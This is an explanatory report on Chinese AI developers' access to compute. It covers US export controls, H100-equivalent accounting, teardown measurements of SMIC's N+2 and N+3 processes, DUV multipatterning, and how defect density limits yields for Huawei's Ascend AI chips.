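# China's access to advanced AI chips: process limits, share of US compute, and the effect on AI developers

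## Chips, process nodes and the rules on selling them to China

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. Chinese AI developers use chips made in China, American chips imported under US licence or smuggled in, and computing power rented remotely from foreign data centres. Analysts disagree about how much computing power this adds up to and whether the shortage limits the models that Chinese companies can build. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from comparing figures that measure different things.

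"Compute" is computing power for training and running AI models. The word can mean a stock of chips or a number of operations performed. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Researchers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second, written FLOPS. One petaFLOPS (PFLOPS) is a million billion operations per second.

### How an AI chip is made

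Chips contain billions of parts that store, move and process data, and most are smaller than a postage stamp, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. AI chips tend to be larger, and several companies contribute to each one.

Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that most of the world's AI developers want. The leading designer in China is Huawei, which makes the Ascend line. Both depend on foundries, companies that manufacture chips other firms have designed. Nvidia uses TSMC in Taiwan, and Huawei uses SMIC, the most advanced foundry in China. Huawei has little choice of foundry because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the US government in 2020 extended its export controls to any firm that uses American technology to make chips for Huawei.

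The foundry prints circuits onto a disc of silicon called a wafer, then cuts it into dies. The logic die does the arithmetic. It needs a constant supply of data, which in leading AI chips comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies placed right beside the logic die. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make HBM, and CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, is trying to mass-produce it. In the last step, packaging, a manufacturer sets the logic dies and memory stacks on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with very dense copper wiring, which links them through thousands of short connections. A logic die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power put several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, joins two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. "Chip" can mean either the die or the finished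 package, and an estimate that counts dies will be at least twice as high as one that counts packages of this kind.

A process node is a generation of manufacturing, such as "7nm" or "3nm". The number is a label and doesn't have to match the size of any part of the chip. Transistor density, in millions of transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²), is a better basis for comparison. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia is using for its 2026 Rubin chips, at roughly 224 MTr/mm². It puts N+3, SMIC's densest process in mass production in 2026, at 113. Node labels are so imprecise that Epoch AI calls N+3 a 7nm process in one passage and a 5–7nm-class process in another.

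SMIC's processes are less dense mainly because of lithography, the step that prints the pattern with light. China cannot buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print much finer features in one pass than the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. SMIC's advanced processes, which it names N+2, N+3 and N+4, all use DUV with multipatterning, which means printing a single layer in several passes, each offset from the last, to get features finer than one pass allows. The extra passes slow production, raise the cost and add chances for error.

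Errors lower yield, the share of dies or packages that work. If defects are spread evenly across a wafer, a larger die is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, the share of dies that work is e^(−D×A), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. At a hypothetical rate of one defect per 1,000 mm², 67% of 400 mm² dies work, but only 45% of 800 mm² dies do. A packaging fault costs more than a die fault because it can waste working dies and memory together.

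Developers use the chips for training and inference. Training is the long computation that sets a model's weights, its internal numbers, from data. Inference is running the trained model to answer users, and it has two stages. During prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. During decode, it produces the answer piece by piece and repeatedly fetches the weights from memory, so memory speed matters more. Developers can reduce the computation needed for training through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one.

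### The H100-equivalent

AI chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of total computing power. Analysts therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same rated arithmetic speed. The H100 began shipping in 2022 and is rated at 1.98 PFLOPS in FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits. Epoch AI lists the Ascend 950DT, which Huawei scheduled for the last quarter of 2026, at 1 PFLOPS in FP8. One 950DT is therefore about 0.5 H100e, and 100,000 of them are about 50,000 H100e.

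US regulators use a similar measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The H100's TPP is about 1,980 × 8, or 15,800, and the 950DT's is 8,000, so the ratio between the two chips is the same on both measures.

Both measures are based on the chip's specifications, and both ignore memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the logic. Huawei sells the 950DT's compute die in another version, the 950PR, with cheaper memory. Both versions are rated at 0.5 H100e, but by Epoch AI's figures the 950DT moves 4 terabytes a second and the 950PR only 1.6, which makes them very different products for decode. The 950DT's bandwidth is comparable to an H100's, so the 0.5 rating may understate its decode performance.

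H100e totals also leave out networking. Chips training one model must keep exchanging results, and they sit idle while waiting for them. Ten thousand chips on one fast network can therefore do things that the same number spread across twenty small data centres cannot, even though the H100e total is identical. Huawei has some strength here. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 Ascend chips in a single high-speed group, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's comparable rack.

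Software differences, however, mean that an H100e total probably overstates the performance of Chinese-made chips, at least for training. Nvidia's programming tools, CUDA, are far more mature than Huawei's equivalent, CANN, and programs on Nvidia chips get closer to the rated speed. McGuire notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, has specifications close to the H100's, but researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek found that it performed only 60% as well.

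### Made, owned, located, usable

Even a careful H100e figure needs a label for the chips it covers, because published estimates use at least four different quantities and writers often confuse them.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. This figure compares one year's output from two companies, so it does not measure China's total compute as a share of the world's or of America's. Other Chinese firms also design AI chips, Nvidia sells to many countries, and chips from earlier years are still running.

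The stock of chips that Chinese companies own has built up over several years from domestic purchases, legal imports and smuggling, less the chips that have worn out. It differs from the stock located in China, because Chinese companies can own machines abroad and foreign companies can own machines in China. The compute available to a developer comes from the machines it owns or rents, excluding those busy with other work.

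If a Malaysian firm owns an Nvidia chip that TSMC made in Taiwan, and rents it from a Malaysian data centre to a developer in Beijing, the developer can train a model on it. But the chip doesn't count among those China produces, those Chinese firms own or those located in China. A smuggled H100 in Shenzhen counts towards Chinese ownership, location and use, but not production. American law long distinguished between ownership and use. McGuire wrote in late 2025 that the export controls let Chinese companies rent American AI chips through the cloud but not own and operate them.

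Usable compute most directly affects what a developer can train. It is also the hardest quantity to observe, because rental contracts are private and companies seldom publish how they divide their machines between training and serving customers.

### The US controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules. An exporter of a controlled item needs a licence, and a good deal then hangs on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial" BIS starts from a refusal; under "case-by-case" review it has no default answer. The main steps were these:

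- 7 October 2022: BIS, in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), restricted advanced AI chips, supercomputer uses, and supplies to Chinese factories making advanced logic chips at 16nm or 14nm and below.
- 17 October 2023: BIS, in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), changed the tests for a restricted chip and extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate.
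- 2 December 2024: BIS, in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), added controls on HBM and on 24 types of chipmaking equipment.
- 9 April 2025: the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China, as Nvidia (2025) disclosed with its quarterly results.
- 15 January 2026: BIS, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
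- 19 November 2026: BIS, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), required licences for chips going to data centres anywhere that supply significant compute to companies headquartered in China.

Nvidia has redesigned its chips for China to stay within the limits in US export rules. The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if its processing speed and the speed of its links to other chips both reached set thresholds. Nvidia responded by slowing the links from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second in the A800 and H800, which it sold in China. DeepSeek used the H800. In 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and added a limit on performance density, which relates a chip's processing performance to its area. Nvidia then reduced processing power instead, producing the H20. By McGuire's comparison, the H20 has less than a sixth of the processing power of an H200, so it rates below 0.17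 H100e. That rating understates the H20's usefulness for inference, the work for which the Congressional Research Service says it is optimised, and the chip kept its HBM.

BIS approved H20 sales again in August 2025, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) recounts that in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the much stronger H200, again in return for a payment. The January 2026 rule restricted such sales to chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, which has about the same arithmetic speed as the H100, meets these limits. Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip rated at 13.5 PFLOPS on four-bit numbers, does not, because its TPP is 54,000. Total shipments of a product to China also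 may not exceed half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States.

US approval has not always led to deliveries. After the US approved sales of the H20, the Chinese government raised security concerns about the chip. On 18 November 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in its latest quarter.

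Rented compute stayed outside the controls the longest. In January 2025, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that would have restricted Chinese access through third countries, but never enforced it. The November 2026 rule rescinded that scheme and set its own threshold. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100s.

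### What "compute-bottlenecked" means

A developer is compute-bottlenecked if it would train larger models, or release them sooner, given more compute and no change in anything else, including staff, data, research ideas and permission to publish. Compute rarely changes on its own, so evidence has to come from what a developer did in the closest real cases, when a shipment arrived or a government cut off its supply.

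Almost any AI developer, American ones included, would find some use for free chips, so it is more informative to ask how much more a developer would do with them and why it lacks compute. A developer is short of chips if it has the money and would pay the world price, but nobody is allowed to sell to it. It is short of money if chips are available but it can't afford them or doesn't expect to earn back the cost. Lifting export controls would help a developer short of chips but do little for one short of money.

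A shortage of chips is easy to confuse with a shortage of money. McGuire reported in late 2025 that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and argued that this was mainly because the Chinese companies could not get the chips. That may be right, but companies with less revenue or less confidence in demand would also spend less, so the spending gap alone is not enough to establish a chip shortage. Neither is a company's complaint that compute is its biggest constraint, which McGuire says DeepSeek has made repeatedly, most recently in its December 2025 paper on its V3.2 model. Better evidence of a chip shortage would be a developer paying well above the list price, renting abroad at a premium, or leaving an approved budget unspent. Turning down chips offered at the ordinary price would suggest that money was the constraint,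 unless the Chinese government had told the developer not to buy.

Export controls can also make computing power more expensive for Chinese developers than for their American rivals, even when Chinese developers can get all the domestic chips they can afford. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 provides about 3.4 times as much rated arithmetic performance per dollar, but roughly the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

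## What chip teardowns show SMIC can make

SMIC has published no roadmap for its most advanced processes, so outsiders learn about them mainly by buying Huawei's phones, cutting open the processors and measuring them. They first identified both N+2 and N+3 in Kirin chips, which Huawei designs for its flagship phones. Most of the published measurements come from TechInsights, which has a reverse-engineering laboratory in Ottawa, and SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm with a newer laboratory in Oregon.

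### How a teardown identifies a process

Analysts first remove the package and photograph the bare die from above. The photograph shows the die's area and how much of it each part of the processor takes up, and may include features that identify the foundry. Individual transistors are too small to measure this way, so they cut thin slices through the die and look at them side-on with an electron microscope.

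In chips of this generation, current runs along thin upright ridges of silicon called fins. A strip called the gate crosses the fins and switches the current on or off, and layers of copper wiring above connect the transistors to each other. Designers build logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that sit in rows of equal height. The gate pitch is the distance from one gate to the next along a row, and the cell height is the height of the row. Reducing either fits more transistors in the same area. The metal pitch, the distance between neighbouring wires, also affects density, because designers have to leave silicon empty where they cannot fit enough wires to connect it.

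These dimensions are usually enough to tell one process from another. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* also reconstructs the full set of masks, the stencils a foundry uses to print each layer.

To turn the dimensions into a density, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, SemiAnalysis's report on the Kirin 9030, use a weighted average of two common circuits:

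density = 0.6 × (density of a NAND gate) + 0.4 × (density of a scan flip-flop)

On N+3, the gate pitch is 57 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) and the cell height is 228 nanometres. A two-input NAND gate, one of the simplest logic circuits, has four transistors and is three gate pitches wide, so its density is 4 ÷ (3 × 57 × 228) transistors per square nanometre, or about 103 million per square millimetre (MTr/mm²). Flip-flops, which each store a single bit, are denser, at about 130 MTr/mm². The weighted average of the two is 113.4 MTr/mm².

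A cross-section does not show what kind of light printed the pattern. Ahmad and Wagner could tell from the wire spacing whether a layer probably needed double or quadruple patterning, but they did not try to identify which layers of TSMC's N6 were printed with EUV. The belief that SMIC made N+3 without EUV therefore also depends on China's inability to buy EUV machines.

### From the Kirin 9000S to the Kirin 9030

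TSMC made Huawei's best phone processors until late 2020, when export controls stopped it. Huawei then used Qualcomm chips limited to 4G. In 2023 it returned to its own designs with the Kirin 9000S, the processor in the Mate 60 Pro. TechInsights concluded from features on the die that SMIC had made the chip. The first measurements showed a process more advanced than SMIC's 14nm, but with larger features than the 5nm processes TechInsights had examined. The gate, fin and lower metal pitches then indicated a 7nm process, SMIC's N+2.

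The Kirin 9000S die measured 107 mm², 2% more than the Kirin 9000, Huawei's last flagship processor from TSMC. TSMC had made the Kirin 9000 on its denser N5 process, so Huawei had to leave something out to keep the new die about the same size. Ahmad and Wagner note that Huawei's N+2 chips had two AI cores, down from three in the Kirin 9000, probably to save area.

Huawei kept using N+2 for the Kirin 9010 and 9020. The Kirin 9030 followed in late 2025 in the Mate 80 series, and TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified its process as N+3, an improved version of SMIC's 7nm technology. TechInsights gave its detailed figures only to subscribers, but Ahmad and Wagner published many of their own in June 2026. For comparison, they also took apart the Helio G99, a cheap phone processor that TSMC makes for MediaTek on N6.

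N+3's gate pitch and cell height are each 9.5% smaller than N+2's, so the same cell takes up about 18% less area. Die photographs are consistent with this. One type of CPU core in the Kirin 9030 has almost the same design as its predecessor in the 9020 but is about 22% smaller. Ahmad and Wagner attribute most of the reduction to the process and the rest to a better layout.

N6 has the same gate pitch as N+3 but a cell height of 240 nanometres. The 5% difference in height accounts for all of N+3's small lead in density. SMIC's cells are shorter partly because it places the electrical contact to each gate directly above the working part of the transistor. N6 has the contact to the side, which takes more room.

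### Density compared with TSMC's processes

| Process | Foundry | Density (MTr/mm²) | Relative to N+3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | TSMC | about 91 | 0.80 |
| N6 | TSMC | 107.7 | 0.95 |
| N+3 | SMIC | 113.4 | 1.00 |
| N5 | TSMC | about 138 | 1.22 |
| N3P | TSMC | about 224 | 1.98 |

Ahmad and Wagner calculated the N6 and N+3 figures from their own measurements and gave the N5 figure for comparison. The N3P figure comes from Epoch AI. The N7 figure follows from TSMC's statement that N6 is 18% denser than N7.

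N+3 is about half as dense as the process Nvidia is using for its 2026 chips. It is also less dense than N5, so the transistors in Huawei's 2025 flagship phone processor were less densely packed than those in the one TSMC made for Huawei five years earlier.

SMIC's lead over N7 is smaller in on-chip memory than in logic. Ahmad and Wagner estimate, from a larger type of cell that they measured, that the most common type of memory cell takes up 0.0260 square micrometres on N+3, a little less than on N7 or N6. Memory shrank by about 19% between N+2 and N+3, but part of that reduction only made up for N+2's unusually large memory cells.

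### Whether N+3 is a 7nm or a 5nm process

Ahmad and Wagner call N+3 SMIC's third-generation 7nm process. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* likewise describes it as most comparable to improved 7nm processes such as N7. Tom's Hardware places it between 7nm and 5nm and doesn't consider it a real generational leap. TechInsights' statements support both views. On 11 December 2025 it found N+3 "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, its *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3's performance as "approaching 5nm-class technology". These statements don't strictly contradict each other, because the first is about feature size and the second is about performance.

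SMIC's N+3 is almost exactly halfway between TSMC's N7 and N5 in density. It is about 24% denser than N7, and N5 is about 22% denser than N+3. The 7nm label fits its origins, since SMIC developed it from N+2, but calling it 5nm-class is harder to justify. The closest TSMC label is 6nm.

### Why Huawei's own figure is 155

Huawei gives a much higher density of 155 MTr/mm² for the Kirin 9030 Pro. Tingbo He, who runs Huawei's semiconductor business, explains in *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026) that the figure is two transistors divided by the product of gate pitch and cell height. Ahmad and Wagner's measurements give 2 ÷ (57 nm × 228 nm), or 154 MTr/mm². Huawei and SemiAnalysis therefore seem to agree on feature sizes and differ only in how they calculate density.

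Huawei's formula counts two working transistors at every gate position, but real circuits need some of those positions to isolate one cell from the next. The NAND gate described above has four transistors across three positions, where the formula would count six. The formula therefore gives an upper limit that ordinary logic doesn't reach. It also raises the figures for other foundries, and would put TSMC's N6 at 146. Huawei's 155 isn't comparable with the 138 for N5, so it doesn't show that SMIC has overtaken N5.

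Neither method gives the number of transistors per square millimetre on the finished chip. He's paper puts the area utilisation of Kirin designs at 68%, so some of the chip holds no cells. Huawei's figure of 238 for its 2026 processor is a different measure because it counts two stacked layers of silicon as one.

### Performance and power efficiency

N+3 has some strengths that the density figure doesn't capture. Its fins are about 9.5 times as tall as they are wide, compared with 7.8 times on N6. Taller fins can carry more current, and narrower ones give the gate better control over it, though both are harder to manufacture. Ahmad and Wagner measured only a handful of cuts and advise treating the numbers as approximate, but the difference between the two processes was consistent.

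SMIC's N+3 process is 38% less dense overall than the densest cells on Intel's 18A, a much more advanced process. N+3's narrowest wires do have a tighter pitch, at 32.5 nanometres compared with the 36 that Intel ships on 18A. But pitch alone makes SMIC look better than it is, because these wires only connect transistors within a cell, and Intel has moved its power wiring to the back of the chip, which leaves more room on the front. Tom's Hardware points out that 18A is also considerably more power-efficient.

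The Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as Android flagships from three years earlier. Its graphics processor was 70% to 79% faster than the Kirin 9020's in two benchmarks, partly because it has six compute units instead of four. The chip's fastest CPU core roughly matches a 2021 Arm design at the same clock speed. Ahmad and Wagner consider this better than the manufacturing process would suggest, and credit Huawei's designers.

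The Kirin is much less power-efficient than Apple's chips. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work on 1 watt, or about 5.4 times as much work per watt. This is partly because Apple uses denser TSMC processes that run at lower voltages, and switching power rises with the square of the voltage. Apple's core designs are also better, and this comparison doesn't separate the two causes. Two of the Kirin's three types of core also failed to hold their maximum rated speed, which suggests a limit on heat, power or stability.

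The newer process did improve efficiency in some cores. The Kirin 9030's smallest cores did 45% more integer work per watt than those in the 9020. The middle cores did 7% less per watt, because their power use rose faster than their performance.

### Foreign parts in the Ascend 910C

Chinese factories made much less of Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. According to Epoch AI, Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large quantities of wafers and HBM during 2024 and 2025.

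The 910C still adds to the compute available in China, whoever made its parts, but it is poor evidence of what Chinese factories can produce. Huawei made some of its 2025 AI chips with stockpiled foreign components, and Epoch AI assumes it will use up the rest of the stockpile in 2026. To maintain output after that, Huawei needs SMIC to replace the TSMC dies and Chinese memory makers to replace the Korean HBM, unless it can smuggle in more. Analysts who treat every Ascend as a Chinese-made chip will overestimate how much SMIC was already producing.

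A teardown covers only the samples opened, and Huawei may use more than one supplier for the same part. Epoch AI writes that many of the 910C's logic dies reportedly came from TSMC, so others may have come from SMIC. Ahmad and Wagner opened several phones with the 16-gigabyte version of the Kirin 9030 and found Samsung memory in some and CXMT memory in others.

Huawei's public claims of independence can be narrower than they sound. *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made components* (Amir, 2026) reported one such claim in September 2026. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are not American, so a chip with Taiwanese logic and Korean memory could also fit that description.

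### The Kirin 9050 Pro

Huawei launched the new chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, on 1 October 2026 in the Mate 90 Pro Max. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* describes an analysis by the video channel Geekerwan, which had a laboratory slice one open. The processor has two dies, one bonded on top of the other. Geekerwan identified the compute die as N+3 and the other die, which holds cache and input/output circuits, as N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this.

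If Geekerwan is right, the gains over the Kirin 9030 came from stacking and design, and N+3 was still SMIC's densest process in a phone on sale in October 2026. Bùi rates N+2 as roughly equal to TSMC's N6, which seems too generous, because Ahmad and Wagner measured a cell on N+2 as taking up about 16% more area than one on N6.

Die photographs by another analysis group, Kurnal Insights, show that each of the two dies is about 120.65 mm², according to *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The site also relays one commentator's guess that few of the finished two-die packages work, since Huawei uses the chip only in the Pro Max and more expensive versions. *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (Chu, 2026), from the state-run Global Times, confirms that the Mate 90 and Mate 90 Pro have other processors, the Kirin 9030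 and 9035. But phone makers also keep their best chips for expensive models to persuade people to pay more, so Huawei's limited use of the chip is weak evidence of low yield. *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, acknowledged before the launch that the company still faced constraints.

### Yield, cost and volume

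A phone on sale with an N+3 processor proves that SMIC can make working N+3 chips and that Huawei can ship them. Taking the phone apart can't establish the yield, the share of dies that work, because chips that failed aren't sold. A working die from a line with a 20% yield can look identical to one from a line with a 90% yield.

SMIC's success with phone processors is also weak evidence that it can make AI chips, which have much larger dies. The Kirin 9030 measures about 140 mm², and each of the two logic dies in Huawei's Ascend 950 measures about 400 mm². If N+3 had a hypothetical five defects per 1,000 mm², the simple yield formula e^(−D×A), where D is defect density and A is die area, implies that about half of the Kirin dies would work but only about 14% of the Ascend dies would. Huawei could sell phones profitably at that defect rate and still struggle to supply data centres.

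Teardowns give some indication of cost. Ahmad and Wagner found wires on N+3 that seem to need quadruple patterning, while N6 needs only double patterning. They conclude that SMIC cannot match N6 on cost. The cross-sections do not show how much more SMIC spends on each wafer or how many wafers it makes.

Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC, on government instructions, is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry group. If Hua Hong starts producing N+3 chips, finding N+3 dimensions in a teardown will no longer prove that SMIC made the chip.

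## Why denser and larger chips are hard to make without EUV

Without EUV, SMIC needs extra steps to print its finest patterns. These steps add cost and leave more defects on each wafer, and defects ruin a much larger share of big AI dies than of small phone processors.

### How DUV machines print lines too fine for one exposure

A lithography machine projects the pattern on a mask onto a wafer coated with photoresist, a film that changes chemically where light hits it. If the lines are too close together, their images merge. In theory, the smallest pitch that one exposure can print is

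smallest pitch = 0.5 × λ ÷ NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, depends on how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The best DUV machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm) and hold water between the lens and the wafer, a technique called immersion, which raises the NA to 1.35. Their limit is about 71 nm, though factories usually stay closer to 80 nm. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so its theoretical limit is about 20 nm even with a lower NA of 0.33.

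Ahmad and Wagner measured pitches of 80 to 82 nm in some of the Kirin 9030's middle wiring layers, which a single DUV exposure can print. The lowest layers have pitches of 32.5 to 44 nm, which are too fine for a single exposure.

One way to reach a 40 nm pitch is to print every second line and then print the others in the gaps. But if the second exposure lands 3 nm to one side, one gap will be 3 nm too wide and the next 3 nm too narrow. Factories can avoid much of this error with self-aligned double patterning, in which a single exposure sets the spacing:

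1. The machine prints lines 80 nm apart in a temporary material.
2. The factory coats them with a thin, even film.
3. It etches the film off the flat surfaces, leaving only the parts on the sides of each line.
4. It removes the original lines. Each one leaves two thin walls, and the walls are 40 nm apart.
5. It etches the pattern of the walls into the layer below.

In quadruple patterning, the factory uses the walls as the starting lines for a second round, which halves the pitch again. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC makes the fins on N+3 this way, printing lines 128 nm apart to get fins 32 nm apart. The wires at a 32.5 nm pitch also seem to need quadruple patterning, while double patterning is enough for those at 38 and 40 nm.

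These methods produce only long parallel lines. To make separate wires, the factory has to cut the lines with further exposures, each of which must be accurately aligned with features much finer than the machine can print directly.

### What the extra steps cost

Extra exposures take more machine time. A 2025 article from the Korean outlet Chosun Biz, reposted on SemiWiki, says a 5nm process normally needs one or two exposures with EUV and at least four with DUV. A factory using DUV would then need two to four times as many exposures for the same layer, and more machines to maintain its output.

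China cannot easily get those machines. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography, still made about 16% of its sales in China in the first half of 2026, but *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) describes access to DUV equipment as tightening. The Straits Times (2026) reported in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* that a Chinese manufacturer had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines for delivery in 2026. However, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese production at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. China's flagship DUV machine also depends on lenses that the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML, according to a Financial Times report cited in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026).

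The wires are also less even. Ahmad and Wagner found that the narrowest wires on N+3 alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm in width, and that their trenches taper more towards the bottom than those in the two layers above. Some taper is intentional because it helps copper fill the trench, but Ahmad and Wagner attribute the amount to the tight pitch and the depth of the trenches.

Every exposure, coating and etch can also damage a die. If a process had 30 extra steps and each left 99% of dies unharmed, 74% of the dies would survive all 30, before counting faults from the rest of the process.

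### How yield falls as dies get larger

The simple yield formula, e^(−D×A), shows what this means for AI chips. Epoch AI assumes for illustration that 70% of Kirin 9020 dies work. Each has an area A of 137 mm², or 1.37 cm², so the defect density D is

D = −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37 = 0.26 defects per cm²

At the same density, a 400 mm² die would have a yield of e^(−4 × 0.26), or 35%.

The formula assumes that defects fall at random. In practice they often cluster, so several may land on one die and none on its neighbours. A common alternative, (1 + A×D/α)^(−α), allows for this, where a smaller α means more clustering. The last column of the table uses α = 2 and the same 70% starting point.

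| Die area | Example | Yield, random defects | Yield, clustered defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² | Kirin 9020 | 70% (assumed) | 70% (assumed) |
| 400 mm² | one die of the Ascend 950 | 35% | 41% |
| 665 mm² | one die of the Ascend 910C | 18% | 26% |
| 800 mm² | close to the largest possible die | 12% | 22% |

Chip designers can get higher yields than either column shows by including spare cores and switching off faulty ones, so that a die with a defect can still be sold. Yield falls steeply with area under either formula, but the exact percentages depend on the assumed 70%.

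Little reliable evidence exists on SMIC's real yields. The Chosun Biz article put the expected yield of SMIC's 5nm process at about 30%, against more than 90% for TSMC's, and quoted a securities analyst who expected SMIC to charge 50% more. These were forecasts for a process that SMIC had not yet put into production. The article also said the Ascend 910C was made on SMIC's 7nm process, though a later teardown found TSMC dies inside.

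The 30% figure also comes without a die size, so it is almost impossible to use. If it refers to a 140 mm² phone processor, the simple formula implies that only 3% of 400 mm² AI dies would work, which would make producing them impractical. If it refers to a 400 mm² AI die, about 66% of 140 mm² phone processors would work, which is close to Epoch AI's assumption.

Rajesh Krishnamurthy, a TechInsights analyst quoted on the website 3DTested, expected N+3 to face "significant yield challenges", particularly because of its tightly spaced wires. The concern is well founded because TechInsights had measured the wires, but it had not measured the yield.

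### Why Huawei made the Ascend's dies smaller

The Ascend 910C has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the smaller dies, because many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

The yield formula supports this explanation. A standard 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm². Ignoring waste at the edges, it has room for 106 dies of 665 mm². At 0.26 defects per cm², about 19 would work, enough for nine chips. The same wafer has room for 177 dies of 400 mm², of which about 62 would work, enough for 31 chips. With the smaller dies, Huawei would get more than three times as many chips and about twice as much working silicon from each wafer.

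TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) identifies smaller dies with advanced packaging as a way for Chinese designers to get reasonable yields and large volumes.

But a chip with less silicon has less room for arithmetic units. The 950 is rated at about half the speed of an H100, while the 910C's specifications were close to the H100's. Huawei also used some of the 950's smaller area for circuits that make the chip easier to program. Huawei seems to have accepted weaker chips so that SMIC could make more of them.

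### A denser DUV process

SMIC's next process, N+4, should be about 20% denser than N+3, though this is a projection because SMIC has published no measurements. Ahmad and Wagner estimate a density of 137.8 million transistors per mm², about the same as TSMC's N5. They assume that SMIC will fit four narrow wires across each standard cell instead of five, which would reduce the cell height from 228 to 198 nm, and that it will reduce the gate pitch from 57 to 54 nm. Intel reached a similar gate pitch without EUV.

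The wiring is harder to shrink. To fit the shorter cells, the pitch of one layer would have to fall from 40 nm to about 35 nm, which would require quadruple patterning instead of double. A second layer would probably need quadruple patterning too, unless SMIC accepted less flexibility in routing the wires. Ahmad and Wagner consider each change plausible but expect the combination to take longer, cost more and leave less margin for error than the move from N+2 to N+3.

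Even a small rise in defects could cancel the gain. If defect density rose from 0.26 to 0.31 per cm², the yield of a 400 mm² die would fall by about as much as N+4 increases transistor density. Each chip would have 20% more transistors, but SMIC would get no more working transistors from a wafer.

Ahmad and Wagner suggest that SMIC could reach about 164 MTr/mm² in the process after that, N+5, by moving the power wiring to the back of the wafer. The wires on the front could then be slightly further apart, but SMIC would have to learn to thin wafers and align patterns on both sides. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to remain about twice as dense as SMIC's throughout.

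### More silicon in each package

Huawei plans to double the performance of its AI chips in each of the next two generations, the Ascend 960 and 970. N+4 can provide only a small part of this fourfold increase. According to Epoch AI, the 960 will still use N+3, and the 970, due in late 2028, will probably use N+4. If performance rises in proportion to the number of transistors, N+4 contributes a factor of 1.2, and the remaining factor of 3.3 has to come mostly from larger dies or more dies in each package.

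The Ascend 960 will come in two versions, due in the first and third quarters of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Huawei (2026) announced a 4,096-chip system for this generation with a total speed of 8,000 PFLOPS in FP8, or just under 2 PFLOPS per chip, which is about the same as an H100.

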